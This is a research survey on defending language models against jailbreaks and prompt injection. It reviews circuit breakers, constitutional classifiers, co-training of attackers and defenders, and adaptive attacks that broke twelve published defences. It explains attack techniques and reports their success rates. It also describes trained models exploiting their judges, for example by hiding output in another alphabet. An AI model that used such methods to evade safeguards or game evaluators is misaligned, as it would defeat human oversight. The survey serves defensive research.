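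Circuit breakers generalised less well across kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues trained a separate version on each of six categories of harmful content, and each version worked best on its own category and similar ones. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalised better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. So although circuit breakers can be trained without examples of attacks, their training data must still cover the content they have to block well.

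The researchers had chosen the training settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks were not entirely new to them, although they were new to the model. All the conversations were single-turn, and circuit breakers later did poorly against ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, in Security Cube's tests on Llama 3 8B. People publicly broke the method within hours of its release, according to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024).

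### Attacking the model's internal values

Like R2D2, latent adversarial training attacks the model while training it to resist, but the attack changes the model's internal activations directly instead of searching for words that cause a harmful response. This is much faster because activations can be varied smoothly, while words have to be replaced whole.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave each harmful request both a harmful answer and a refusal. At each step, the attack looks for a small change δ to the internal values that makes the harmful answer more likely:

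attack: choose δ to minimise loss(harmful answer), with the size of δ limited

defence: adjust the weights to minimise loss(refusal) while δ is in place

The attack acts on four layers spread through the model, and only while the model processes the request. The training also includes ordinary conversations, or a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on them. An attacker who can only type prompts could not alter the model's internal values directly, as this attack does. But a model that still refuses under this attack may also resist prompts that would have had a similar effect.

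The researchers combined this method with refusal training and a similar attack on the numerical form of the input. On Llama 3 8B, they compared the result with refusal training alone.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
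| Many-shot prompts combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

After refusal training, the model refused every plain harmful request, but PAIR succeeded more often than before. Training with the internal attacks reduced the success rate of every attack below its original level, even though the training included no written jailbreaks. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. A manual check showed that the judge sometimes wrongly flagged responses as harmful, so the real success rates may all be lower.

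On Llama 2, the combined method needed nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 also used about 36 times as many processor hours as the combined method. But Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts that jailbroke their Llama 3 model when they tested it by hand.

### Large synthetic datasets

Static training can also cover more kinds of attack if the dataset is large and varied enough. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) created about 262,000 training examples by having language models rewrite requests with tactics taken from real jailbreaks. Each rewrite combined two to seven tactics, and filters removed any that went off topic or lost their harmful intent.

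The dataset, WildJailbreak, has four types of prompt: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and harmless requests written in the same style. The last type is meant to stop a model from learning to refuse anything elaborate or theatrical.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of this dataset. The full mix had 50,000 examples of each type.

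| Safety data added | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only, plain and disguised | 0.2% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |

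Trained without harmless examples, the model blocked almost every jailbreak but also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like one. Adding harmless examples nearly eliminated these refusals but raised the jailbreak success rate by 1.5 percentage points.

The table also shows that the training generalised narrowly. Training on plain requests barely helped against jailbreaks, as expected from Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation. Jailbreak-style training was a poor substitute for plain examples, because one in five plain harmful requests still worked after it.

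The 1.7% figure comes from new prompts made the same way as the training data. On DAN, a separate set of jailbreak templates written by people, the model trained on the full mix let through 14.0% of attacks, compared with 66.0% for the model with no safety data. The protection carried over to these attacks, but the failure rate was about eight times as high as on the familiar kind.

### Training on three attacks and testing on nine

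The results so far come from large training sets or long training runs. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked in *AttentionSwitch* how much a defence could learn from as few as 30 prompts. Half of the prompts were harmless, and the rest were split equally among plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. They tested the defence on 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine attacks, six of which were not in the training set.

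AttentionSwitch adjusts a language model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, without changing the model's weights. It learns which heads to adjust, about 20% of them in the main experiment, and multiplies each chosen head's output by a factor that depends on the prompt, to strengthen or weaken its influence. Earlier methods chose the heads first and then worked out the adjustments, while AttentionSwitch learns both together.

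The table shows the results with 120 training prompts on OpenChat-3.5, the most vulnerable of the models before training. ASGuard also rescales attention heads, and DDPO adds a learned signal to one layer.

| Defence | Attacks rejected | Ordinary harmless requests answered | Harmless but harmful-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| AttentionSwitch | 97.4% | 97.0% | 7.6% |
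| ASGuard | 97.6% | 70.8% | 35.6% |
| DDPO | 94.3% | 93.8% | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 99.6% | 10.8% | 96.4% |

The fine-tuned model rejected the most attacks, but it also rejected almost everything else. Its MMLU score fell from 63.5% to 24.2%, close to what random guessing would get on four-option questions. The training had damaged the model in general, and its apparent robustness was partly a side effect of that damage.

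The rejection rates combine familiar and unfamiliar attacks, but AttentionSwitch's is high enough to limit how badly it could have done on the unfamiliar ones. If each attack contributed equally to the test, and all 56 or so failures came from the six new attacks, it would still have rejected about 96% of the prompts from those attacks. However, most of the attacks Obidov and colleagues describe are related to GCG, so an "unseen" attack may often be a different way of searching for similar text. With only 30 training prompts, the overall rejection rate on OpenChat was 91.6%, so the number of examples also mattered.

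### Retraining a guard after each new attack

Peng and colleagues assumed that some new attacks will always get through. They designed a method called rapid response to block a whole class of jailbreaks soon after the first example appears. The method retrains a guard model, so the main model's abilities stay intact.

In one study, researchers used the EasyJailbreak toolkit to generate attacks from six strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo and encoded requests. The defender sees one successful attack from each strategy. A language model then describes how each attack works and writes similar ones for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The defender trains the guard, Llama Guard 2, on these new attacks together with harmless conversations, and adjusts the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

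The researchers tested each strategy in its original form and in a version the guard had not seen. For example, the training attacks might encode requests with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, while the new version used Morse code. Averaged over three target models, retraining cut attack success by 99.6% for the original versions and 93.6% for the new ones. Refusals of harmless WildChat messages rose only slightly, though the guard had trained on other messages from the same collection.

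Most of the benefit came from the generated copies. When the researchers trained the guard on only the six original examples, repeated many times, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the copies. A defence that wrote text-matching rules from the same material did well on the original attacks but much worse on the new versions, so how a defence learns from the copies also matters.

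The unfamiliar attacks in this test were variations on known strategies, which is what a company would expect from someone trying to get around a recent fix. The test doesn't show how the guard would handle a completely new strategy. Rapid response also depends on the company spotting the first successful attack quickly, and on that attack doing little damage. Peng and colleagues accept that the approach may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm.

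### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guard models for such cases, mainly requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before building them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried fine-tuning a model on attacks that had worked against it (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The fine-tuning did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

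The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals and permits explanations of household chemicals. A language model writes requests and responses on both kinds of topic, and other software translates them, rephrases them or applies known jailbreak techniques to them. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new data.

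The first system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input. The other checked the response as the model generated it, estimating after each token whether the complete response would be harmful, so the system could stop a response partway through.

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of their test questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of them succeeded, but the prototype defence would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it.

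The next version, for chemical weapons, was much more selective. The researchers expanded the list of harmless topics, used more training data and adjusted the thresholds. They also left out attacks from automated red teaming, because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too similar to forbidden content. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

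Sharma and colleagues tested generalisation with 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques missing from the training data. Some were new, and others targeted classifiers specifically. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. The researchers set the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, so the held-out attempts may have influenced the tuning, though not the training. Classifiers trained with more data and a wider range of disguises generally did better.

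The harmless topics improved security as well as usability. When the researchers removed the synthetic harmless examples and held the false-alarm rate fixed, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. A classifier that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and attacks can score below that threshold. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A classifier with a low refusal rate on general traffic can therefore still block many legitimate questions from chemists.

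### Cheaper classifiers that see the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around the first system. One scatters a harmful request through harmless material, such as a long piece of code, and has the model reassemble it. The other makes the model answer in coded language, which looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Both can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

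The new design replaces the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request. It was about 50% more expensive to run, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

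In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the main model's internal values into a harm score. The model has already computed those values, so the probe costs almost nothing. The difficulty is training it on examples labelled only as a whole, since a harmful conversation can begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time and gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two:

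final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Paid red-teamers tested each version with eight questions. In the table, an attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost, relative to the old system | Production traffic refused |
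|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is clear. The three newer systems did better than the old one in security testing, but only one to five vulnerabilities were found in each, too few to show which of the three is strongest. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so much of that improvement came from something other than the new architecture.

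No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. No one in the programme had found one for the two-stage system without the probe either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

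## Training the attacker and the defender together

In co-training, the attacker is a language model that trains alongside the defender, so when the defender closes one weakness, the attacker has to find another. A fixed library of attacks, by contrast, doesn't change when a model learns to resist it. R2D2's attacker was a search algorithm that could not improve through training.

Early methods alternated between training the attacker and training the target model. *MART* (2023) trained an attacker to write harmful prompts, then trained the target on those prompts paired with its own safe answers. *SEAS* (2024) argued that this used only prompts the target could already answer safely, and instead paired a safe and a risky response to the same prompt. *MTSA* (2025) applied alternating training to conversations and rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success.

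### The game and its guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe co-training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker picks a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model gives the exchange a score r. An unsafe response scores −1. A safe one scores between 0 and 1, depending on its quality. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it:

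min over attackers, max over defenders: average of r(prompt, response)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. If it gave an unsafe response to even one prompt, an attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score at −1. But a defender that refused everything would never score below 0, so the original defender could do better by changing its strategy, and the pair would not be at equilibrium.

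The proof assumes that a refusal always counts as safe, and "safe" means only that the reward model rates a response as safe. It also does not show whether training will reach an equilibrium. The real training adds rewards for things like correct formatting. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on the players' strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within those limits.

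Random responses weaken it further. A defender that answered a prompt perfectly nine times out of ten and harmfully once would average 0.8, well above zero. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) therefore use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker would never choose. At that equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe response. But they consider it generally intractable to compute for a language model because there are too many possible prompts and responses, so they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn.

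### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model for both players. Each round has four steps:

1. As the attacker, the model receives a request and rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
2. As the defender, the same model responds to the rewritten prompt. Both roles reason privately before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning.
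3. WildGuard, a guard model, labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the shared weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. It compares each output only with others from the same role, so that the opposing rewards don't cancel out.

The defender gains points for a harmless response and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses them for the reverse. The attacker's main reward is the opposite of the defender's, so it can also gain points by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. This discourages the defender from refusing everything. A further reward encourages the attacker to preserve the original request's intent.

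Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues fixed this by also training the model on its own earlier answers to harmless prompts, which raised the score to 38.1% but lost some of the protection. With this addition, the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests fell from 74% to 37%, and PAIR's fell from 22% to 11%. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded on 66% of requests, down from 76%.

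### The 17.33% gain

To test whether the learning attacker mattered, Liu and colleagues trained the same model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks and with the same extra conversation training. They report that Self-RedTeam was 17.33% safer than this version and scored higher on AlpacaEval (38.1% against 35.5%).

The 17.33% is an average of relative changes on 11 measures, two of which concern harmless prompts. About nine of the 17 points come from a single measure, the success rate of plain harmful requests in a test set called WildGuardTest, which fell from 0.3% to zero and so counts as a 100% improvement. The average for the other ten measures is about 9%. Some of the larger changes are more meaningful, such as the drop in success rate from 50.5% to 37.2% for WildJailbreak's disguised requests and from 8.4% to 6.4% for HarmBench's stored attacks.

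The advantage was smaller on other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two versions were almost equal on HarmBench, and the defender-only version had a slightly higher AlpacaEval score. On DAN's human-written jailbreaks, Self-RedTeam did slightly worse than defender-only training on all four models that already had safety training. Its most consistent gains were on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the requests used to train the attacker.

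Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, two methods that train without written jailbreaks. Latent adversarial training blocked more attacks than Self-RedTeam on Llama 3.1 8B, but the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 95% after Self-RedTeam. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported almost no over-refusal with their own version on Llama 3 8B, so the side effects seem to depend heavily on the model and set-up. Circuit breakers did better than Self-RedTeam on some attacks against Llama but barely changed Qwen2.5-7B.

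Training with Self-RedTeam took about 45% longer than defender-only training when neither included the conversation examples. It used no extra memory, which is one reason Liu and colleagues chose a single model.

### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that sharing weights makes the defender unsafe, because it can then also write harmful attacks. Sharing weights can also weaken the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that their Llama attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, while the Qwen attackers almost never refused.

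Paulus and colleagues also object to a zero-sum reward. If the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender fails, it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about harmful requests. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models with different goals. The attacker's goal is to get a compliant answer to a harmful request or an evasive answer to a harmless one, and gibberish counts as neither.

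They then ran several attacks directly on Qwen2.5-7B and on versions trained with each method, using the weights that Self-RedTeam's developers published. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's trained attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

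AdvGame was much stronger against attacks written in natural language, the kind it trains on, but no better against GCG. Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success by only 17% here, compared with 39% in Liu and colleagues' own test and 28% in Wen and colleagues'.

The studies also differ on how much Self-RedTeam reduces utility. On Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues report that the AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the public code, and its score fell from 29.9% to 13.1%. AdvGame kept the Llama model's score but made the model overcautious, so that it answered only 70% of WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 99% before training.

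Several methods from 2026 also use separate models. *CHASE* (2026) updates the attacker and defender in turn and gives neither access to the other's weights. Wen and colleagues first teach their attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, because an untrained attacker often refused the task. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard model against a growing collection of attack strategies and leaves the target model unchanged, so the same guard can protect several models.

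### Whether the attacker needs to learn

Three studies tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and got different results. The table compares defenders trained against fixed attackers with defenders trained against learning attackers. The attack success rates are for WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. The chat scores come from AlpacaEval, except for Paulus and colleagues' scores, which come from Arena-Hard, a similar test.

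| Study | Attack success, fixed attacker | Attack success, learning attacker | Chat score, fixed attacker | Chat score, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 56.6% | 48.9% | 35.6 | 34.9 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 16.6% | 8.5% | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| Wen and colleagues | 12.7% | 19.8% | 23.5 | 33.2 |

In Wen and colleagues' test, the defender trained against a fixed attacker blocked more attacks than the co-trained defender, but it answered fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts (81% compared with 95%). Some of its apparent robustness therefore came from over-refusal.

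The fixed opponents also differed in strength. Liu and colleagues used a static set of prompts, and Paulus and colleagues used an attacker that had learned only to produce the right format. Wen and colleagues froze an attacker that already knew their 20 strategies. A learning attacker may therefore add more protection when the fixed opponent it replaces is weak. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, where the fixed attacker was strong, the main benefit of a learning attacker was a more useful model.

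### Attackers that repeat themselves

Once an attacker finds a trick that works, training gives it little incentive to find others. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and had GPT-4o sort about 250 of its attacks by tactic. The most common tactic accounted for 86% of them, compared with 30% for Self-RedTeam's attacker, which trained alongside its defender through self-play. Attacks were also 17.8% more diverse under self-play when measured by embedding similarity, which compares the meanings of texts numerically.

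A changing defender doesn't always prevent this collapse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together using the PyRIT toolkit and found that the attacks became less diverse. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same request and reinforces the better ones. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem.

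Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect with different models and measured it as follows:

diversity retention = average distance between the trained attacker's prompts for the same request ÷ the same average for the untrained attacker

After 12 rounds, three runs had retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, while the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady progress. An early diversity check would also have missed the loss in two of the runs, because diversity rose well above its starting level before it fell. Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which makes the reported confidence intervals less reliable, but the three runs agree closely.

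These results don't flatly contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who sampled attacks on many requests, while Tava compared eight attacks on each request. An attacker could vary its tactics between requests but produce much the same attack for any one request. Tava also rewarded the attacker only for success.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The attacker mainly looks for prompt injections and has had less training on jailbreaks. In early experiments with one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor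 them.

### Players that exploit the judge

Both players learn from a judge's score, so both can improve by exploiting its mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more common.

Wallace and colleagues' attackers found ambiguous prompts that made an automatic grader record a violation when the defender had responded reasonably. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker no reward if it answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to do so. They also gave the defender no reward for switching to another alphabet, which could hide a response's content from the judge.

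Paulus and colleagues normally used a judge that sees two responses together and picks the better one. When they replaced it with a judge that scored each response separately, the rewards during training looked better, but the defender was worse. HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time instead of 4.7%, and WildJailbreak attacks 30.8% instead of 8.5%. Comparing two responses is easier than scoring each one accurately, so a judge that compares them may make fewer errors that can be exploited.

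Liu and colleagues argue that Self-RedTeam's gains are not an artefact of its judge, WildGuard. PAIR's success rate also fell when measured with HarmBench's classifier, which was not used in training. When they trained with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, eight of 11 safety measures improved further. This is good evidence against simple overfitting to WildGuard, although different judges can still make the same mistakes.

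The judge can also change during training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender because a fixed judge may become unreliable as they improve. *ARES* (2026) searches for prompts on which the model behaves harmfully and the reward model fails to detect it, then repairs both models. A judge that is being trained can still drift, so someone has to check it against labels from outside the training loop.

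### Defenders tuned to their partner

Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved at first, then found fewer ways past the defender, until neither was improving against the other. The researchers describe this as an equilibrium, but it was not the one in their theorem, at which no prompt would produce an unsafe response. X-Teaming, which uses different methods from the trained attacker, still succeeded on 85% of requests to the trained model, down from 95%.

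Training against a wider range of opponents should help. *ReSI* (2026) chooses new attack sources and training methods each round. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a fixed defender did worse against unfamiliar ones, while those trained through self-play improved against both earlier and later defenders. But varied attackers from the same training process can still share tendencies.

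An independent test needs a different attacker from the one used in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's prompt injections and also evaluated it with GPT-Red, which succeeded less than 4% of the time in new scenarios. This shows that the defence carried over to new tasks, but not that it would stop a different attacker. Wallace and colleagues also kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks, several datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

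Their most independent test used prompt injections that people had written for a competition in late 2025. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but the competitors were targeting earlier models and had no chance to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6's defences.

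## Why defences that pass a fixed library fail against adaptive attackers

The attacks in a fixed library are usually older than the defence being tested, and nobody has tuned them to it. The competition prompts that failed against GPT-5.6 had a similar limitation, because the people who wrote them had never seen its defences. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and then designs or adjusts an attack to get past it. Researchers have broken dozens of published defences this way, including many with near-perfect scores against standard attacks.

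### The attacker knows the design

The 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advising developers to assume that attackers know exactly how a defence works, because the method is unlikely to stay secret.

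A defence can still rely on a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random choices for each input meet this standard. If the defence instead adds the same secret random value to every output, an attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the actual output to recover the secret.

Random testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate search for weaknesses. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who looks for one may find it quickly.

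Carlini and colleagues therefore consider an evaluation fundamentally flawed if it makes no serious attempt to defeat the specific defence. Running well-known attacks at their default settings is not enough, since their designers tuned them against older defences. But a defence should also come with a threat model that states what the attacker can do, and an attack outside that model doesn't break the defence. For example, a defence against small changes to an image has not failed if someone defeats it by tampering with the network's weights.

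### How image defences kept failing

These rules came from a decade of work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a neural network mislabels it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and evaded all of them. On images of handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial images from a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade it. When they aimed the same attack at the defended system, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger.

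Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* why many defences had looked strong. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. Seven of the nine defences they studied from a leading conference removed the gradient or made it random or useless. Images that fooled the network still existed, but the standard attacks could not find them. The paper's new techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

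Adversarial training held up better. A model trained at every step on new attacks against its current version still classified 47% of attacked images correctly. R2D2 later applied the same idea to language models.

By 2020, almost every paper on a new image defence included an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless got around all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The papers proposing these defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

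### A standard test that partly worked

Automation could still catch many of the failures. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence and has no settings to tune. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth needs only the classifier's outputs.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. It was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

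*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. To keep the scores reliable, it excluded three kinds of defence that often stop standard attacks without making a classifier much more robust: those that have no usable gradient, make random choices, or run an optimisation process on every input.

RobustBench also flags suspicious results. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, so if the fourth attack finds many failures that the gradient attacks missed, the gradients are probably misleading. This happened with a model whose developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and the fourth attack with 30 random restarts reduced it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues invite others to submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy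 anyone has found.

According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images.

### Why text is harder to standardise

An image benchmark can define the permitted attacks exactly. On one RobustBench leaderboard, for instance, an attack may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. A jailbreaker, however, can rewrite the entire prompt, and Chao and colleagues note that there is no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

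Gradients are also less useful for text than for images, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that algorithms that need little compute break image defences far better than people do, but skilled people routinely outperform automated attacks on language models.

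Many defences for language models would also break RobustBench's rules. A defence that randomly scrambles each prompt is not deterministic, and one that uses a second model to rewrite the prompt blocks the gradient.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argued that language-model research had forgotten the lessons of image research. Most papers tested their defences on old prompts or ran generic attacks with small budgets. In October 2025 the team reported attacks on 12 well-known defences. For each one, they chose the methods that seemed most likely to work from four kinds:

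- a gradient attack, GCG, which they used on only one defence because they consider such attacks unreliable on text
- a language model that learned to write better attacks through reinforcement learning
- a search program in which a language model kept revising the most promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario
- more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement learning attacker also received the methods section of each defence's paper, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. In one case, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times.

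The table gives the best automated results in the main experiments. Most of the 12 defences had originally reported success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
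| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | At least 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |

The gap in success rates between static and adaptive attacks was especially large for the prompting defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Static attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

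Defences trained on known attacks did no better. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search program succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit breakers, which had let through an average of 3.8% of attacks on Llama 3 8B in their developers' tests, failed on every HarmBench request. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites an earlier study that had already reached a 100% success rate against both released circuit-breaker models by attacking the numerical form of the input.

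Nasr and colleagues conclude, as image researchers did, that training a model on fixed or weak attacks doesn't teach it to resist strong ones. They think training helps only if it optimises new attacks as it goes, and then only against the kinds of attack it uses. Even that may not be enough. Data Sentinel's developers had trained its detector in a contest with an attacker, but the reinforcement learning attacker still bypassed it every time.

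Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a suspect text stops a model from repeating a secret key, and MELON runs an agent twice and compares its actions. Secrecy gave MELON some protection on Llama 3.3 70B, but the search program still succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked, compared with 95% with them.

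### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both attempted. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

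A good search program may therefore be about as effective as one skilled person, but it cannot replace a large and varied group of people. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers tell human testers how a defence works and that academic researchers spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand.

### What the success rates do not show

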